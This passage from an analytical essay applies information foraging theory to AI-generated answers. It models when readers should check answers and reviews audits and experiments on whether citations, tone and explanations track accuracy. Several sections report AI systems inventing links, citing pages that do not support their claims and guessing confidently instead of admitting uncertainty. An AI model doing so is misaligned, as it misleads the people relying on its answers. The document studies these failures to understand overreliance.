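The claim that chatbots have no patches is strongest for an answer without citations, because the user has no links to compare and no other page in view. Charnov's rule for leaving a patch also depends on a falling yield, but a chatbot will write another paragraph for as long as the user keeps asking.

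Even here, the user can turn to other sources. *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026) describes blind people who look for technical help in both accessibility forums and AI tools. It treats forum threads and AI responses as patches, and it interprets switching between sources as a response to falling rewards. The paper makes this interpretation after the fact and doesn't test it, but it shows that a chat can be one patch among several for someone who keeps using other sources.

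The usability expert Jakob Nielsen, in *Information Foraging Theory*, calls the chatbot a "walled patch". Asking it another question takes almost no effort, while leaving for the open web takes more, so people stay. The theory's prediction depends on where the patch's border is drawn. If the whole chat is the patch, the next patch is far away and Charnov's rule predicts a long stay. If each reply is a patch, the next one is seconds away, and the rule predicts that people will skim each reply and quickly ask for another. Both could be true at once, but a researcher has to choose a border before the result can count for or against the theory.

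Following a cue in a chat also differs from following a link, which normally leads to a page that someone has already written. When a user asks about an intriguing term in a reply, the model writes an explanation on request, whether or not the term refers to anything real. In *Conversations over Clicks* (2025), one such promising cue led to "AI-generated nonsense".

An answer with links does have separate patches, in the sense that each link leads to a page with its own borders and the reader can compare several sources.

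However, the reader may have little reason to open the linked pages. Suppose someone planning a trip gets 14 useful facts from an answer that takes a minute to read. A linked page contains those 14 facts and seven new ones, and takes five and a half minutes to open and read, so it provides 1.3 new facts a minute. Typing another question takes 30 seconds. If the next answer also provides 14 new facts in a minute of reading, the reader gains 9.3 new facts a minute, including the typing time. A forager who counts only new facts will keep asking questions and never open the link. Even if the page corrected two errors and the reader counted each correction as a new fact, its rate would rise only to 1.6.

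The reader may also have needed just one fact, in which case the search ends before they consider any link. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) quotes a participant who had links and a web search available but did not verify an answer "because I found the AI tool to summarize all key information".

Among generated answers, an AI summary above search results leaves the most of the old environment in place. The ordinary results still appear below it with their titles and snippets, so the reader can see at least some alternatives. But the summary comes first. SNIF-ACT 2.0, Fu and Pirolli's model, simulates a web user who works down a page and stops reading when another link no longer seems worth the time. A summary that answers the question gives the reader a reason to stop before reaching the first result. Around 60% of all Google searches now end without a click to an outside site, according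 to *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026).

The patch assumption therefore fails completely only when an answer has no citations and the reader does not look elsewhere. In the other two cases, the patches exist, and the theory predicts that many people will not open them.

### The scent of a true answer and a false one

Scent might still help if wrong answers had a weaker scent than right ones. The table applies Fu and Pirolli's formula to two answers to the question of when the Eiffel Tower opened. The true answer is "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889", and the false one gives 1899. It uses the formula's attention weights with invented association strengths, summed over the goal words "Eiffel", "Tower" and "opened".

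| Word in the answer | Attention | Total strength with the goal | Contribution to scent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel | 0.082 | 16 | 1.31 |
| Tower | 0.067 | 14 | 0.94 |
| opened | 0.055 | 7 | 0.38 |
| 1889 (true answer only) | 0.045 | 7 | 0.31 |
| 1899 (false answer only) | 0.045 | 3 | 0.13 |

The true answer has a scent of 2.95 and the false one 2.77. If these were two links, people would pick the true one 54% of the time under the formula's choice rule. The true answer scores higher only because 1889 is a famous date that often appears near the tower's name. If the year were the twentieth counted word in a longer answer, the gap would shrink to less than 0.01.

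For an obscure fact, such as the year a village hall opened, neither the correct year nor a wrong one would have any association with the goal, so their scents would be identical. Kalai and colleagues expect language models to make the most errors on these rarely mentioned facts, where the formula is least useful.

This is an inference from the formula, not a finding about readers. Fu and Pirolli designed the formula for links, and a reader who already knows the date will reject 1899 however strong its scent. Newer models also measure relevance rather than truth. *PatchScout* (2026), which presents a program that collects web pages on a theme, defines scent as the probability that a link leads to a relevant page.

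### Checking as a foraging decision

Readers who can't smell an error have to decide whether to look for one. Foraging theory can describe this decision if the cost of acting on a wrong answer counts as a loss. Four quantities matter:

- p is the chance that the answer is wrong.
- d is the chance that a check catches the error if there is one.
- L is the loss from acting on a wrong answer.
- c is the cost of checking.

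A check saves an average of p × d × L, so it's worth making when

p × d × L > c

Suppose a check takes two minutes and catches half of all errors, and that acting on a wrong answer wastes 20 minutes. Checking then saves time on average only if the chance of an error, p, is above 2 / (0.5 × 20) = 0.2. If the chance is 30%, the two-minute check saves an average of three minutes. If it is 10%, the check saves an average of only one minute, so the reader does better to accept the answer unchecked.

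Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, derives essentially the same rule for people reading research papers, who can trust a paper, verify it or ignore it. If checks catch every error, verifying is better than trusting when the chance that the paper is wrong, multiplied by the damage from using a wrong result, exceeds the effort of verifying. Kuhle also allows for checks that miss some errors, which gives the rule above.

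Because the reader can also ignore an answer, checking makes sense only up to a certain chance of error. If a right answer in the example is worth 20 minutes to the reader, checking makes sense when the chance of an error is between 20% and 60%. Above 60%, the answer isn't worth the reader's time even with checking, and the reader should look elsewhere from the start.

Checks can also lead people to reject right answers, which neither version of the rule takes into account. If a check leads the reader to reject 5% of right answers, each worth 20 minutes, the threshold for checking rises from 20% to about 27%, so a poor check may be worse than no check.

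The chance of catching an error depends on the kind of check. Asking a second AI system is quick, but it may repeat the mistake. In research cited by Kuhle, Kim and colleagues studied more than 350 language models and found that on one leaderboard two models gave the same answer 60% of the time when both were wrong. Reading an independent source takes longer but may catch more errors.

The threshold depends heavily on the stakes and on how long a check takes. If a wrong answer would waste 2,000 minutes, or about 33 hours, a two-minute check is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 0.2%. If the loss is still 20 minutes but a well-placed link shortens the check to 12 seconds, the threshold falls from 20% to 2%. This is the theory's best argument for putting links next to claims.

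Participants in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) said they verified LLM answers more when mistakes would matter, for example in a university essay, although 11% said they did not verify them at all.

### What happens as errors become rarer

Below the threshold, a reader who follows the rule accepts every wrong answer. This counts as complete overreliance, even though checking would waste time. The next table applies the original numbers to 1,000 answers. Time lost includes time spent checking and the consequences of accepting wrong answers.

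| Share of answers that are wrong | Best policy | Wrong answers accepted | Share of wrong answers accepted | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Check every answer | 250 | 50% | 7,000 minutes |
| 30% | Check every answer | 150 | 50% | 5,000 minutes |
| 19% | Check none | 190 | 100% | 3,800 minutes |
| 5% | Check none | 50 | 100% | 1,000 minutes |

When the share of wrong answers falls from 30% to 19%, the number of wrong answers the reader accepts rises from 150 to 190. The reader is still better off, because the time saved on checking outweighs the extra mistakes. An experimenter who measured only overreliance would see this as a sharp decline in people's judgment.

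The table supports part of Bender's warning about systems that are right 95% of the time. Readers catch a smaller share of the errors than they would with a system that is right half the time, but they accept 50 wrong answers instead of 250. The more accurate system would be more dangerous only if something else changed. For example, people might use it for many more questions, or for questions where a mistake does far more harm. They might also assume its average error rate holds for a kind of question it often gets wrong.

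In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), Anthis, Cha and colleagues tested how people respond to rarer errors. They showed 577 people an AI tool that drew ten diagrams and got one, three or five of them wrong. Participants could then bid for a chance to use the tool and win 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. The average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. If the tool had kept succeeding at the same rates, those chances would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents.

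People relied on the tool more when it made fewer errors, but they adjusted much less than the odds justified. They had to write their own prompts, so some may have doubted their own skill as well as the tool's. The bids also measure willingness to use the tool, not willingness to accept its output unchecked.

A valid cue can make checking worthwhile again by showing where errors are more common. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and citations appear in 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. The overall error rate of 10% is too low to justify checking every answer. But 50 of the 140 uncited answers, or 36%, are wrong. Checking only the uncited answers takes 280 minutes and catches 25 of the 50 errors, which saves 500 minutes. If the checks never mislead the reader, overreliance falls from 100% to 75% and the reader still accepts every right answer.

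Readers may use a worse cue. Some respondents in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) said they verified an answer when something in it looked "suspicious". This cue works for obvious errors, but it leads people to skip the check when an answer's only errors are hard to spot. The paper adds that people may become either less or more inclined to check as mistakes get rarer or subtler.

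### Evidence that people weigh the costs

The threshold describes what a careful reader should do. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that real people behave in a broadly similar way. Earlier experiments had mostly found that AI explanations did not reduce overreliance, and some researchers blamed cognitive biases or misplaced trust. Vasconcelos and colleagues propose that people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against its rewards, so many won't read an explanation if doing so takes about as much effort as solving the problem.

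Five studies tested this with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was normally right 80% of the time. In some conditions, it also explained its choice by highlighting a path through the maze, which went through a wall when the suggestion was wrong.

Without explanations, people accepted more wrong suggestions in medium-sized mazes than in small ones. Highlighted paths made no clear difference at either size, but they reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which took the most effort to solve alone. Overall accuracy also rose there, which suggests the highlights did more than make people reject suggestions in general.

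The form of the explanation mattered too. People overrelied more when they got a list of written directions, such as "left, up, right", than when they got a highlighted path, which was easier to check. The list worked no better than no explanation. In an exploratory test with 15 people, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong suggestion.

In another study, people overrelied less when each correct maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent, as the threshold rule predicts. At an error rate of 20%, finding and correcting every error would earn an average of 10 cents a maze under the larger bonus and 0.2 cents under the smaller one. At the 20 cents a minute that the researchers usually paid participants, those sums are worth 30 seconds and 0.6 seconds of work.

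These results show that overreliance changes with the effort and rewards involved, which is evidence against it being a fixed weakness of the human mind. They don't show that people estimate anything like p × d × L. They also don't distinguish people who didn't try to check a large maze from those who tried and missed the error. A harder maze may lower d as well as raise c.

Errors are also easier to see in the mazes than in chatbot answers. Anyone who looks closely at the explanation, a highlighted path, can see it cross a wall. In the two answers about the Eiffel Tower, nothing on the page shows that 1899 is wrong. A citation is comparable to the highlighted path only once the reader has opened it and found the relevant passage. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that they used perfect explanations in a low-stakes game, and that their results may not extend to generated content or more serious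 decisions.

### From foraging to farming

In *Information Farming*, Azzopardi and Roegiest (2026) think that generative AI needs a different metaphor. They compare its arrival to the change from hunting and gathering to agriculture. A forager finds information that already exists, whereas a farmer plants a prompt and shapes what grows. The user can ask for more detail ("growing"), shorten an answer ("pruning"), remove errors ("weeding") and save a good prompt for reuse ("re-planting"). Azzopardi and Roegiest predict that farming will increasingly displace moving from patch to patch, although they see the two as complementary.

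The cultivation metaphor describes long chats better than the patch model does. It fits a text that keeps growing, with follow-up questions as the cultivation. It also allows for users improving an answer, not just accepting or rejecting it.

Detecting errors, though, depends on weeding, which Azzopardi and Roegiest acknowledge probably takes more effort than pruning. A user can see that an answer is too long, but has to find an error before removing it. In their example of weeding, the user tells the system that its formula for Bradford's law, a rule about how articles are spread across journals, is wrong and supplies the correct one. This user already knew the formula, but someone who asked because they didn't know it would have no way to recognize the error.

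Azzopardi and Roegiest expect farming to bring higher yields for less effort. Whether it takes less effort depends on which tasks are counted. According to *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), an interview study of regular language model users, the tool saves time only if prompting, verifying and repairing together take less effort than the old way of working. Suppose an answer makes ten claims that each take two minutes to check, and prompting and repairs take another eight minutes. The total is 28 minutes, only two minutes less than half an hour of ordinary research. With twelve claims to check, the total would be 32 minutes, which is slower than ordinary research.

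Nielsen similarly argues that generated answers reduce travel time almost to zero, but that any checking users have to do adds to handling time. Nielsen also sees farming as a development of enrichment, which was already part of Pirolli and Card's theory, and concludes that the original models need no modification. The comparison with enrichment is limited, however, because Scatter/Gather sorted documents into clusters without changing them, whereas a prompt produces new sentences that may be false even if every document they draw on is accurate.

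### Counterfeit cues

Nielsen's main worry is that AI can fake the scent of quality. He compares this to what happens to seabirds that find food by the smell of dimethyl sulfide, a compound that algae release. Algae also grow on plastic floating in the sea, so the plastic smells like food and the birds swallow it. Nielsen argues that for most of the web's history, fluent prose, a confident expert tone, a clean layout and footnotes took real effort to produce, so people learned to treat them as signs of value. AI can now produce them with almost no effort.

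Most of these features are credibility cues rather than scent in the strict sense because, as Nielsen notes, a chatbot's answer arrives before the user can "sniff" it. The distinction affects the remedy, since better link titles improve scent but don't help a reader who has already believed a well-written answer.

The argument about effort resembles one in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026), a position paper on scientific publishing. The paper argues that nobody can judge from the surface of a scientific work whether it is reliable, because generation makes work plausible and only verification can test its reliability. Nielsen concludes that people should rely on signals that remain hard to fake, such as a reputation built over years.

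However, a cue can be easy to produce and still be valid. If a system adds a citation only after a separate program has confirmed that the cited page supports the claim, the citation is very easy for the system to produce but still appears more often with right answers. Developers can put the same easily produced cues on every answer, but the cues lose their validity only to the extent that developers do so.

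## Audits: whether the cues in AI answers track accuracy

Nielsen's worry about counterfeit cues is justified if wrong answers have the same citations, layout and assured tone as right ones. Researchers can test this without readers by collecting answers from a real system and comparing them with known facts or with the pages the answers cite. To measure a cue's validity, an audit must establish both whether each answer is right and whether it has the cue. Most of the audits below establish only one of the two.

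### How much a cue changes the chance of error

Bayes' rule gives the chance that an answer is wrong once a reader has seen a cue:

P(wrong | cue) = P(cue | wrong) × P(wrong) / [P(cue | wrong) × P(wrong) + P(cue | right) × P(right)]

Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, so an answer has a 10% chance of being wrong before the reader looks at any cue. The table compares two cues that each appear in 90% of right answers. The weak cue also appears in 80% of wrong answers, and the strong cue in 20%.

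| | Weak cue | Strong cue |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | 10 points | 70 points |
| Right answers with the cue | 810 | 810 |
| Wrong answers with the cue | 80 | 20 |
| **Chance that an answer with the cue is wrong** | **9.0%** | **2.4%** |
| Right answers without the cue | 90 | 90 |
| Wrong answers without the cue | 20 | 80 |
| **Chance that an answer without the cue is wrong** | **18.2%** | **47.1%** |

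Seeing the weak cue barely changes the chance of error. Its absence nearly doubles the chance to 18%, but that is still below the 20% at which the two-minute check in the earlier example becomes worthwhile. A reader who followed that rule would check no answers, with or without the cue. With the strong cue, the same reader would check the 170 answers that lack it, which include 80 of the 100 errors. Slightly more than half of those 170 answers are right, so even a strong cue's absence is a better reason to check an answer than to reject it.

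### From invented sources to irrelevant ones

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose. A real study of adults might support a sentence about a drug's dose and still be a bad guide for a parent treating a child.

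*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 audit of AI search engines by Liu, Zhang and Liang as evidence that such systems often fail to cite accurately and sometimes attribute claims to irrelevant or nonexistent sources. Since the 2023 audit, developers have added "deep research" tools, which run many searches and write long reports, and auditors have begun to use language models as judges, which lets them check tens of thousands of statements.

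Invented links were still common in early 2025. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, a study by Columbia University's Tow Center published in Columbia Journalism Review, tested eight AI search tools on excerpts from 200 news articles, ten from each of 20 publishers. The tools had to identify each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They got more than 60% of the 1,600 queries wrong, according to Fortune (2025), and Search Engine Land's *AI search engines often make up citations and answers* reports that over half of the responses from Gemini and Grok 3 contained invented or broken links. The articles were easy to find with an ordinary Google search, which returned the original among the first three results for each excerpt. But few people ask a chatbot to identify an article from an excerpt, so 60% is not an error rate for everyday questions.

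A newer audit, *OpenBioRQ* (2026), found that AI models often cite real sources that don't fully support their claims. It tested three models on unsolved questions in biomedicine. Nearly all the sources they cited existed; the exceptions were some clinical-trial numbers that GLM-5.1 made up. An AI judge then compared each claim with the title and abstract of the cited paper. It rated the claim as fully supported for 41% of DeepSeek-V4's citations, 30% of Qwen3.6's and 4% of GLM-5.1's. The judge may have missed support elsewhere in the papers, though a second judge also ranked GLM-5.1 last.

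Van Dort and Heuss (2026) may have found part of the reason. According to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), they looked inside a model that answers from retrieved documents and found that whether it adds a citation to a sentence is separate from where the sentence came from. A model could therefore write a sentence from its training data and then cite a page on the same subject.

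### How often cited pages support the claims

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 800 medical questions like those patients commonly ask. Its program, SourceCheckup, splits each answer into single statements and uses a language model to judge whether the cited sources support each one. It checked 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Between 50% and 90% of answers, depending on the model, lacked full support. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported, and nearly half the answers lacked full support.

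Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, audited a system that far more people use. They ran 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026 and collected the 7,583 AI Overviews that appeared. They had a language model compare 98,020 claims with the text of the cited pages and give each claim one of five labels.

| Label | What the cited pages contain | Share of claims |
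|---|---|---|
| Clear | Direct support | 84.6% |
| Vague | Support only in broader or less specific terms | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | Conflicting information | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A contradiction of the claim | 2.7% |
| Omitted | Nothing that supports the claim | 7.0% |

Xu and colleagues count the first two labels as support, a fairly generous standard that leaves 11.0% of claims unsupported. One claim labelled vague was that the 2026 Oscars would end around 10:30 p.m., a time listed on a cited page for the 2025 ceremony. One labelled incorrect was that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon. According to the cited page, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

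The method also counts some supported claims as unsupported, because the researchers could not check social media posts and some weather pages had changed by the time they downloaded them. If every claim that might have been backed by a social media post was in fact supported, the rate would fall to about 5.3%.

Deep-research tools vary much more. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues put 303 questions to nine systems in August 2025. The set included 168 debate questions, such as why alternative energy cannot replace fossil fuels, and 135 questions from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. The researchers counted a statement as unsupported if none of the sources listed with the answer backed it up, and a citation as accurate if the cited page supported the sentence it was attached to. The table gives results for five deep-research tools and GPT-5's ordinary web search.

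| System | Sources listed | Statements per answer | Unsupported statements | Accurate citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 18.3 | 141.6 | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| Gemini deep research | 33.2 | 23.9 | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5 web search | 13.5 | 34.9 | 58.9% | 31.4% |
| YouChat deep research | 57.2 | 52.7 | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 3.6 | 36.7 | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Perplexity deep research | 7.7 | 30.1 | 97.5% | 58.0% |

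A long list of sources is a poor sign that an answer's statements are supported. YouChat listed three times as many sources as GPT-5 deep research and had six times its rate of unsupported statements. Some of the individual figures look unreliable, so the wide differences between systems are more believable than any single rate. It is hard to see how 58% of Perplexity's citations could be accurate when its sources supported almost none of its relevant statements, and the paper's text gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3% instead of 50.3%.

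These audits all depend on AI judges, which are better at some tasks than others. Xu and colleagues' judge agreed with human reviewers on 98 of 100 sampled claims. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports that SourceCheckup's judge agreed with the consensus of doctors more often than doctors agreed with each other. In *DeepTRACE*, the correlation between the judge and human reviewers was a moderate 0.62. Models do much worse when they have to decide whether a reference is real. In *GhostCite* (2026), 13 models tried to separate 50 valid references from 50 invalid ones and averaged 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

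An automated audit can also report a large effect that comes from its instrument and not from the papers it checks. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) gives this warning in correcting its first version, which had reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers led to nothing.

### Whether supported answers are more often right

To test whether support is a valid cue, an audit has to measure both whether the cited page supports a claim and whether the claim is true. A page can support a false claim or fail to mention a true one.

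*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) reports an audit of 1,609 AI Overviews. Oumi, an AI company, collected them by running searches from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions with known answers. About 91% of the overviews gave the right answer, but only 39% were both right and fully supported by their sources. Oumi also sorted all 4,876 claims in the overviews by whether the cited text supported them.

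| | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overviews with the right answer | 63% of all claims | 29% of all claims | About 68% |
| Overviews with a wrong answer | 4% of all claims | 4% of all claims | About 50% |

The difference is about 18 points, although Webb gives rounded figures and the true value could be anywhere from about 12 to 25. Support is therefore a valid but fairly weak cue. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a claim comes from an overview with a wrong answer is about 6% if the claim is supported and about 12% if it isn't.

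The gap might be larger for the sentence that answers the question. Oumi graded only that answer for accuracy but checked every claim for support, so an overview with the wrong date might also contain several true, well-supported facts about the same person.

Oumi found that a third of claims lacked support, three times the rate Xu and colleagues found. Part of the difference probably comes from the questions, since SimpleQA is meant to be hard and trending searches often concern well-documented events. Oumi also compared claims only with the passages that Google's links highlight, so it would miss support elsewhere on the page, whereas Xu and colleagues used the full pages.

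The accuracy of AI answers and how well their links support them can move in opposite directions. On 158 questions that Oumi ran before and after Google upgraded AI Overviews from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, wrong answers fell from 11% to 6%, but the share of overviews that were right and fully supported also fell, from 52% to 38%. A reader who checked the links would have found more problems in the more accurate system.

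A Google spokesperson disputes these results in the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of a New York Times article, saying that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't reflect what people search for. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about three points of their scores on Google's corrected version. This answers the objection about errors better than the one about what people search for.

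Two cases from the article show what a reader would find after clicking. One overview said Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987 instead of 1986. It linked to a Facebook post that didn't give the date, a travel blog that was inexact and a Wikipedia page that gave both years, so checking would have raised doubts without settling them. Another overview said there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, but it linked to the organization's own list, where a reader who found his name would have caught the error.

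The kind of source is an even weaker cue. Overviews cited Facebook 5% of the time when they were accurate and 7% when they were inaccurate. If 9% of overviews are wrong, one that cites Facebook has about a 12% chance of being wrong. Xu and colleagues scored the credibility of cited sites from 0 to 1 using ratings by experts and the public, with Reuters at 1 and Facebook at 0.407. They found almost no correlation (about 0.045) between a source's credibility and support for the claims. A respectable name in the list of links is therefore very weak evidence that the overview has reported its sources correctly.

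The audits of news answers use broader categories. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC evaluated 2,709 responses from the free versions of AI assistants, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Assistants Show Significant Issues In 45% Of News Answers*. The EBU (2025) reports that 45% had at least one significant issue, 31% had serious sourcing problems (missing, misleading or incorrect attributions), and 20% had major accuracy problems. In the EBU and BBC report, 72% of Gemini's responses had a significant sourcing issue, while every other assistant was below 25%. ASIS International notes that significant issues in answers to BBC-specific questions fell from 51% in an earlier BBC study to 37% in this one.

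We cannot tell from these figures whether good sourcing is a valid cue, because they leave out how often the two problems occurred together. The overlap must have been at least 6% of responses, since only 45% had any significant issue. If the overlap was exactly 6%, sourcing problems were about as common in accurate responses as in inaccurate ones, and good sourcing had no validity. If it was 20%, every inaccurate response had a sourcing problem, compared with 14% of accurate ones, a validity of 86 points.

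Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) has a similar limitation. It describes a test by the company Forum AI in which four chatbots' answers about elections failed on "accuracy, bias, or source selection" 90% of the time. Nearly 36% of the answers contained a factual error, but the combined failure rate doesn't show whether those answers also had poor sources.

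Even where support from the cited pages is a valid cue to an answer's accuracy, readers can use it only by opening the links. Every AI Overview that Xu and colleagues collected had at least one citation, and the median was eight, so the presence of a citation has zero validity as a cue to accuracy. Audits cannot measure how many people open the links or whether eight links make a wrong answer more convincing.

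### Length, layout and tone

The same audits provide much less evidence about the other cues, partly because their methods remove those cues. Xu and colleagues' software discarded section headings before it checked the claims, and Oumi converted screenshots of the overviews to plain text. Neither audit reports whether right and wrong answers differ in their use of headings or bullet points.

If each claim had an independent 11% chance of lacking support, an overview with five claims would be fully supported 56% of the time, and one with 20 claims only 10% of the time. A long answer is therefore more likely to contain an unsupported claim, even if each of its claims is as reliable as those in a short one. In practice, unsupported claims seem to cluster in the same overviews. Xu and colleagues found that 42% of overviews were fully supported, while this calculation predicts 22% for an overview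 of average length, about 13 claims.

Comparing different systems can suggest the opposite. GPT-5 deep research wrote by far the longest answers in *DeepTRACE* and had the lowest rate of unsupported statements. This result might help someone choose a tool, but it doesn't show that GPT-5's longer answers are better than its shorter ones.

Correct and incorrect answers sounded about equally confident in a 2026 test of Google's AI search features by Common Sense, an organization that reviews technology for families, according to Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026). The Tow Center researchers found that chatbots rarely declined to answer when they should have, and that paid versions gave more confidently incorrect answers than free ones. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues scored confidence only for answers to the debate questions, and compared the scores with how one-sided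 the answers were, not with whether they were correct.

A chatbot's answer can be wrong because it leaves out a caveat. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes a test in which the British fact-checking charity asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, but several models described rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Such an answer would look clear and direct to anyone who didn't already know that the rules differ.

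### How often models guess

A model that doesn't know an answer can give the reader the clearest possible cue by admitting it. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares AI models, measures how often this fails to happen with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall. The firm calls the result the "hallucination rate", but it is easier to understand as a guess rate:

guess rate = wrong answers / questions the model did not answer correctly

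This measure leaves out every question the model got right, so it is not an overall error rate. The next table shows two imaginary models, each given 100 questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 90 | 40 |
| Wrong answers | 6 | 6 |
| Questions declined | 4 | 54 |
| Guess rate | 60% | 10% |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 6% | 6% |
| Wrong answers as a share of answers given | 6.3% | 13.0% |

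Model A is six times as likely as model B to guess when it lacks the correct answer, yet both give six wrong answers. Model B's answers are about twice as likely to be wrong, because it has the correct answer to far fewer questions. A reader would be wrong to trust model B's answers more because of its lower guess rate.

The rate at which models give wrong answers to questions they can't answer correctly can change a great deal from one model to the next. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a wrong answer to 92% of such questions, while GPT-6 Astra, at its highest effort setting, did so for 51%, with no loss of accuracy.

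Such a large drop fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that guessing depends partly on what developers reward. A lower guess rate reduces overreliance without requiring any skill from readers, because they see fewer wrong answers. It doesn't help them recognize the remaining guesses, unless the model words those differently from its other answers.

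## Experiments that add or remove sources and explanations

When a model guesses, the reader has only the answer and its cues to judge by. To see how readers use these cues, researchers can choose which answers are right, add or remove a cue, and count how many answers people accept. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) did this with sources and explanations in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They use "explanation" to mean the supporting detail a chatbot gives for its answer, such as population figures in an answer about Brazil. It need not describe how the model arrived at the answer.

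### Watching people use ChatGPT

The researchers began with a small study to find out which features people pay attention to. In June 2024, 16 people thought aloud on video calls while they used ChatGPT to answer three questions each: one on general knowledge, one on health or law, and one in mathematics. They could send as many messages as they liked and open any links ChatGPT gave them, but could not search the web themselves.

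ChatGPT's first reply was right in 34 of the 48 cases and wrong in 13, and it didn't answer in one. People ended up agreeing with 33 of the right answers and nine of the wrong ones. Discrimination, the gap between those two agreement rates, was about 28 percentage points, though this estimate is based on very few wrong answers. People who agreed with a wrong answer were at least as confident (averaging 6.15 on a seven-point scale) as those who agreed with a right one (5.97).

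The participants then tried the same questions again with suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain why its answer might be wrong. People gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases. In the other three they moved from a wrong answer to a right one, and in two of those ChatGPT had changed its own answer. Confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. One reason people gave for feeling more confident was that ChatGPT had repeated itself.

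Opening sources seemed to help more. Across both rounds, people gave the right answer in 11 cases where ChatGPT gave a wrong one, and they had checked a source in seven of them. One participant had to work out how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled from square to square. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong, and the participant accepted its answer until they noticed the mistake by checking a source. In four of the 30 cases in which people checked sources, however, they still agreed with a wrong answer.

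Participants also noticed contradictions. ChatGPT told one participant that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo, and also that each city had hosted them twice. Those who noticed such contradictions often asked more questions, and some then reached the right answer.

### Adding one feature at a time

Kim and colleagues then ran a preregistered experiment with 308 American adults. Each person answered eight two-choice questions with the help of prewritten replies from a fictional AI called Theta. Four of the replies were right and four were wrong. In each set of four, one reply was a bare answer, one added a one-paragraph explanation, one added three links, and one added both. People could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search elsewhere and didn't tell them whether Theta was right.

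| What the reply contained | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

Discrimination is negative in the first two rows because of how the researchers chose the questions. They took 32 questions from National Geographic Kids books of odd facts, tested them on 50 people, and kept 12 that fewer than half answered correctly. On these questions the wrong answer usually seems more plausible, so people who saw a bare answer agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong. The differences between rows are therefore more informative than the values in each row.

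Adding sources to a bare answer lowered agreement with wrong answers by 10.0 points and raised agreement with right ones by 6.2, widening the gap between the two by 16.2 points. The margin of error on that change is about 10 points if each reply counts as an independent observation. Adding an explanation to a bare answer raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. The gap widened by 6.4 points, with a margin of error of about 9, so explanations may not have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

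### Which effects were statistically significant

The significance tests support this reading, but they are easy to misread. Kim and colleagues analyzed agreement with Theta and the accuracy of people's final answers separately. In each analysis, they tested for interactions, meaning whether a feature had a different effect when Theta was right than when it was wrong. For agreement, the interaction with Theta's correctness was significant for sources (p = 0.002) but not for explanations. For accuracy, it was significant for explanations (p < 0.001) but not for sources.

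The reversal follows from the arithmetic. The analysis works with log odds, the logarithm of the share of people who agree divided by the share who don't. Let a be the change in the log odds of agreeing with right answers when a feature is added, and b the change for wrong answers. On a two-choice question, anyone who agrees with a wrong answer is wrong, so whatever raises agreement with wrong answers lowers accuracy by the same amount. This gives:

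interaction for agreement = b − a

interaction for accuracy = −b − a

The next table shows these, calculated from the raw percentages for replies that had only one of the two features. Bold marks the interactions that Kim and colleagues found significant.

| Feature added | a | b | Interaction for agreement | Interaction for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | +0.6 | +0.3 | −0.3 | **−0.9** |
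| Sources | +0.3 | −0.5 | **−0.8** | +0.2 |

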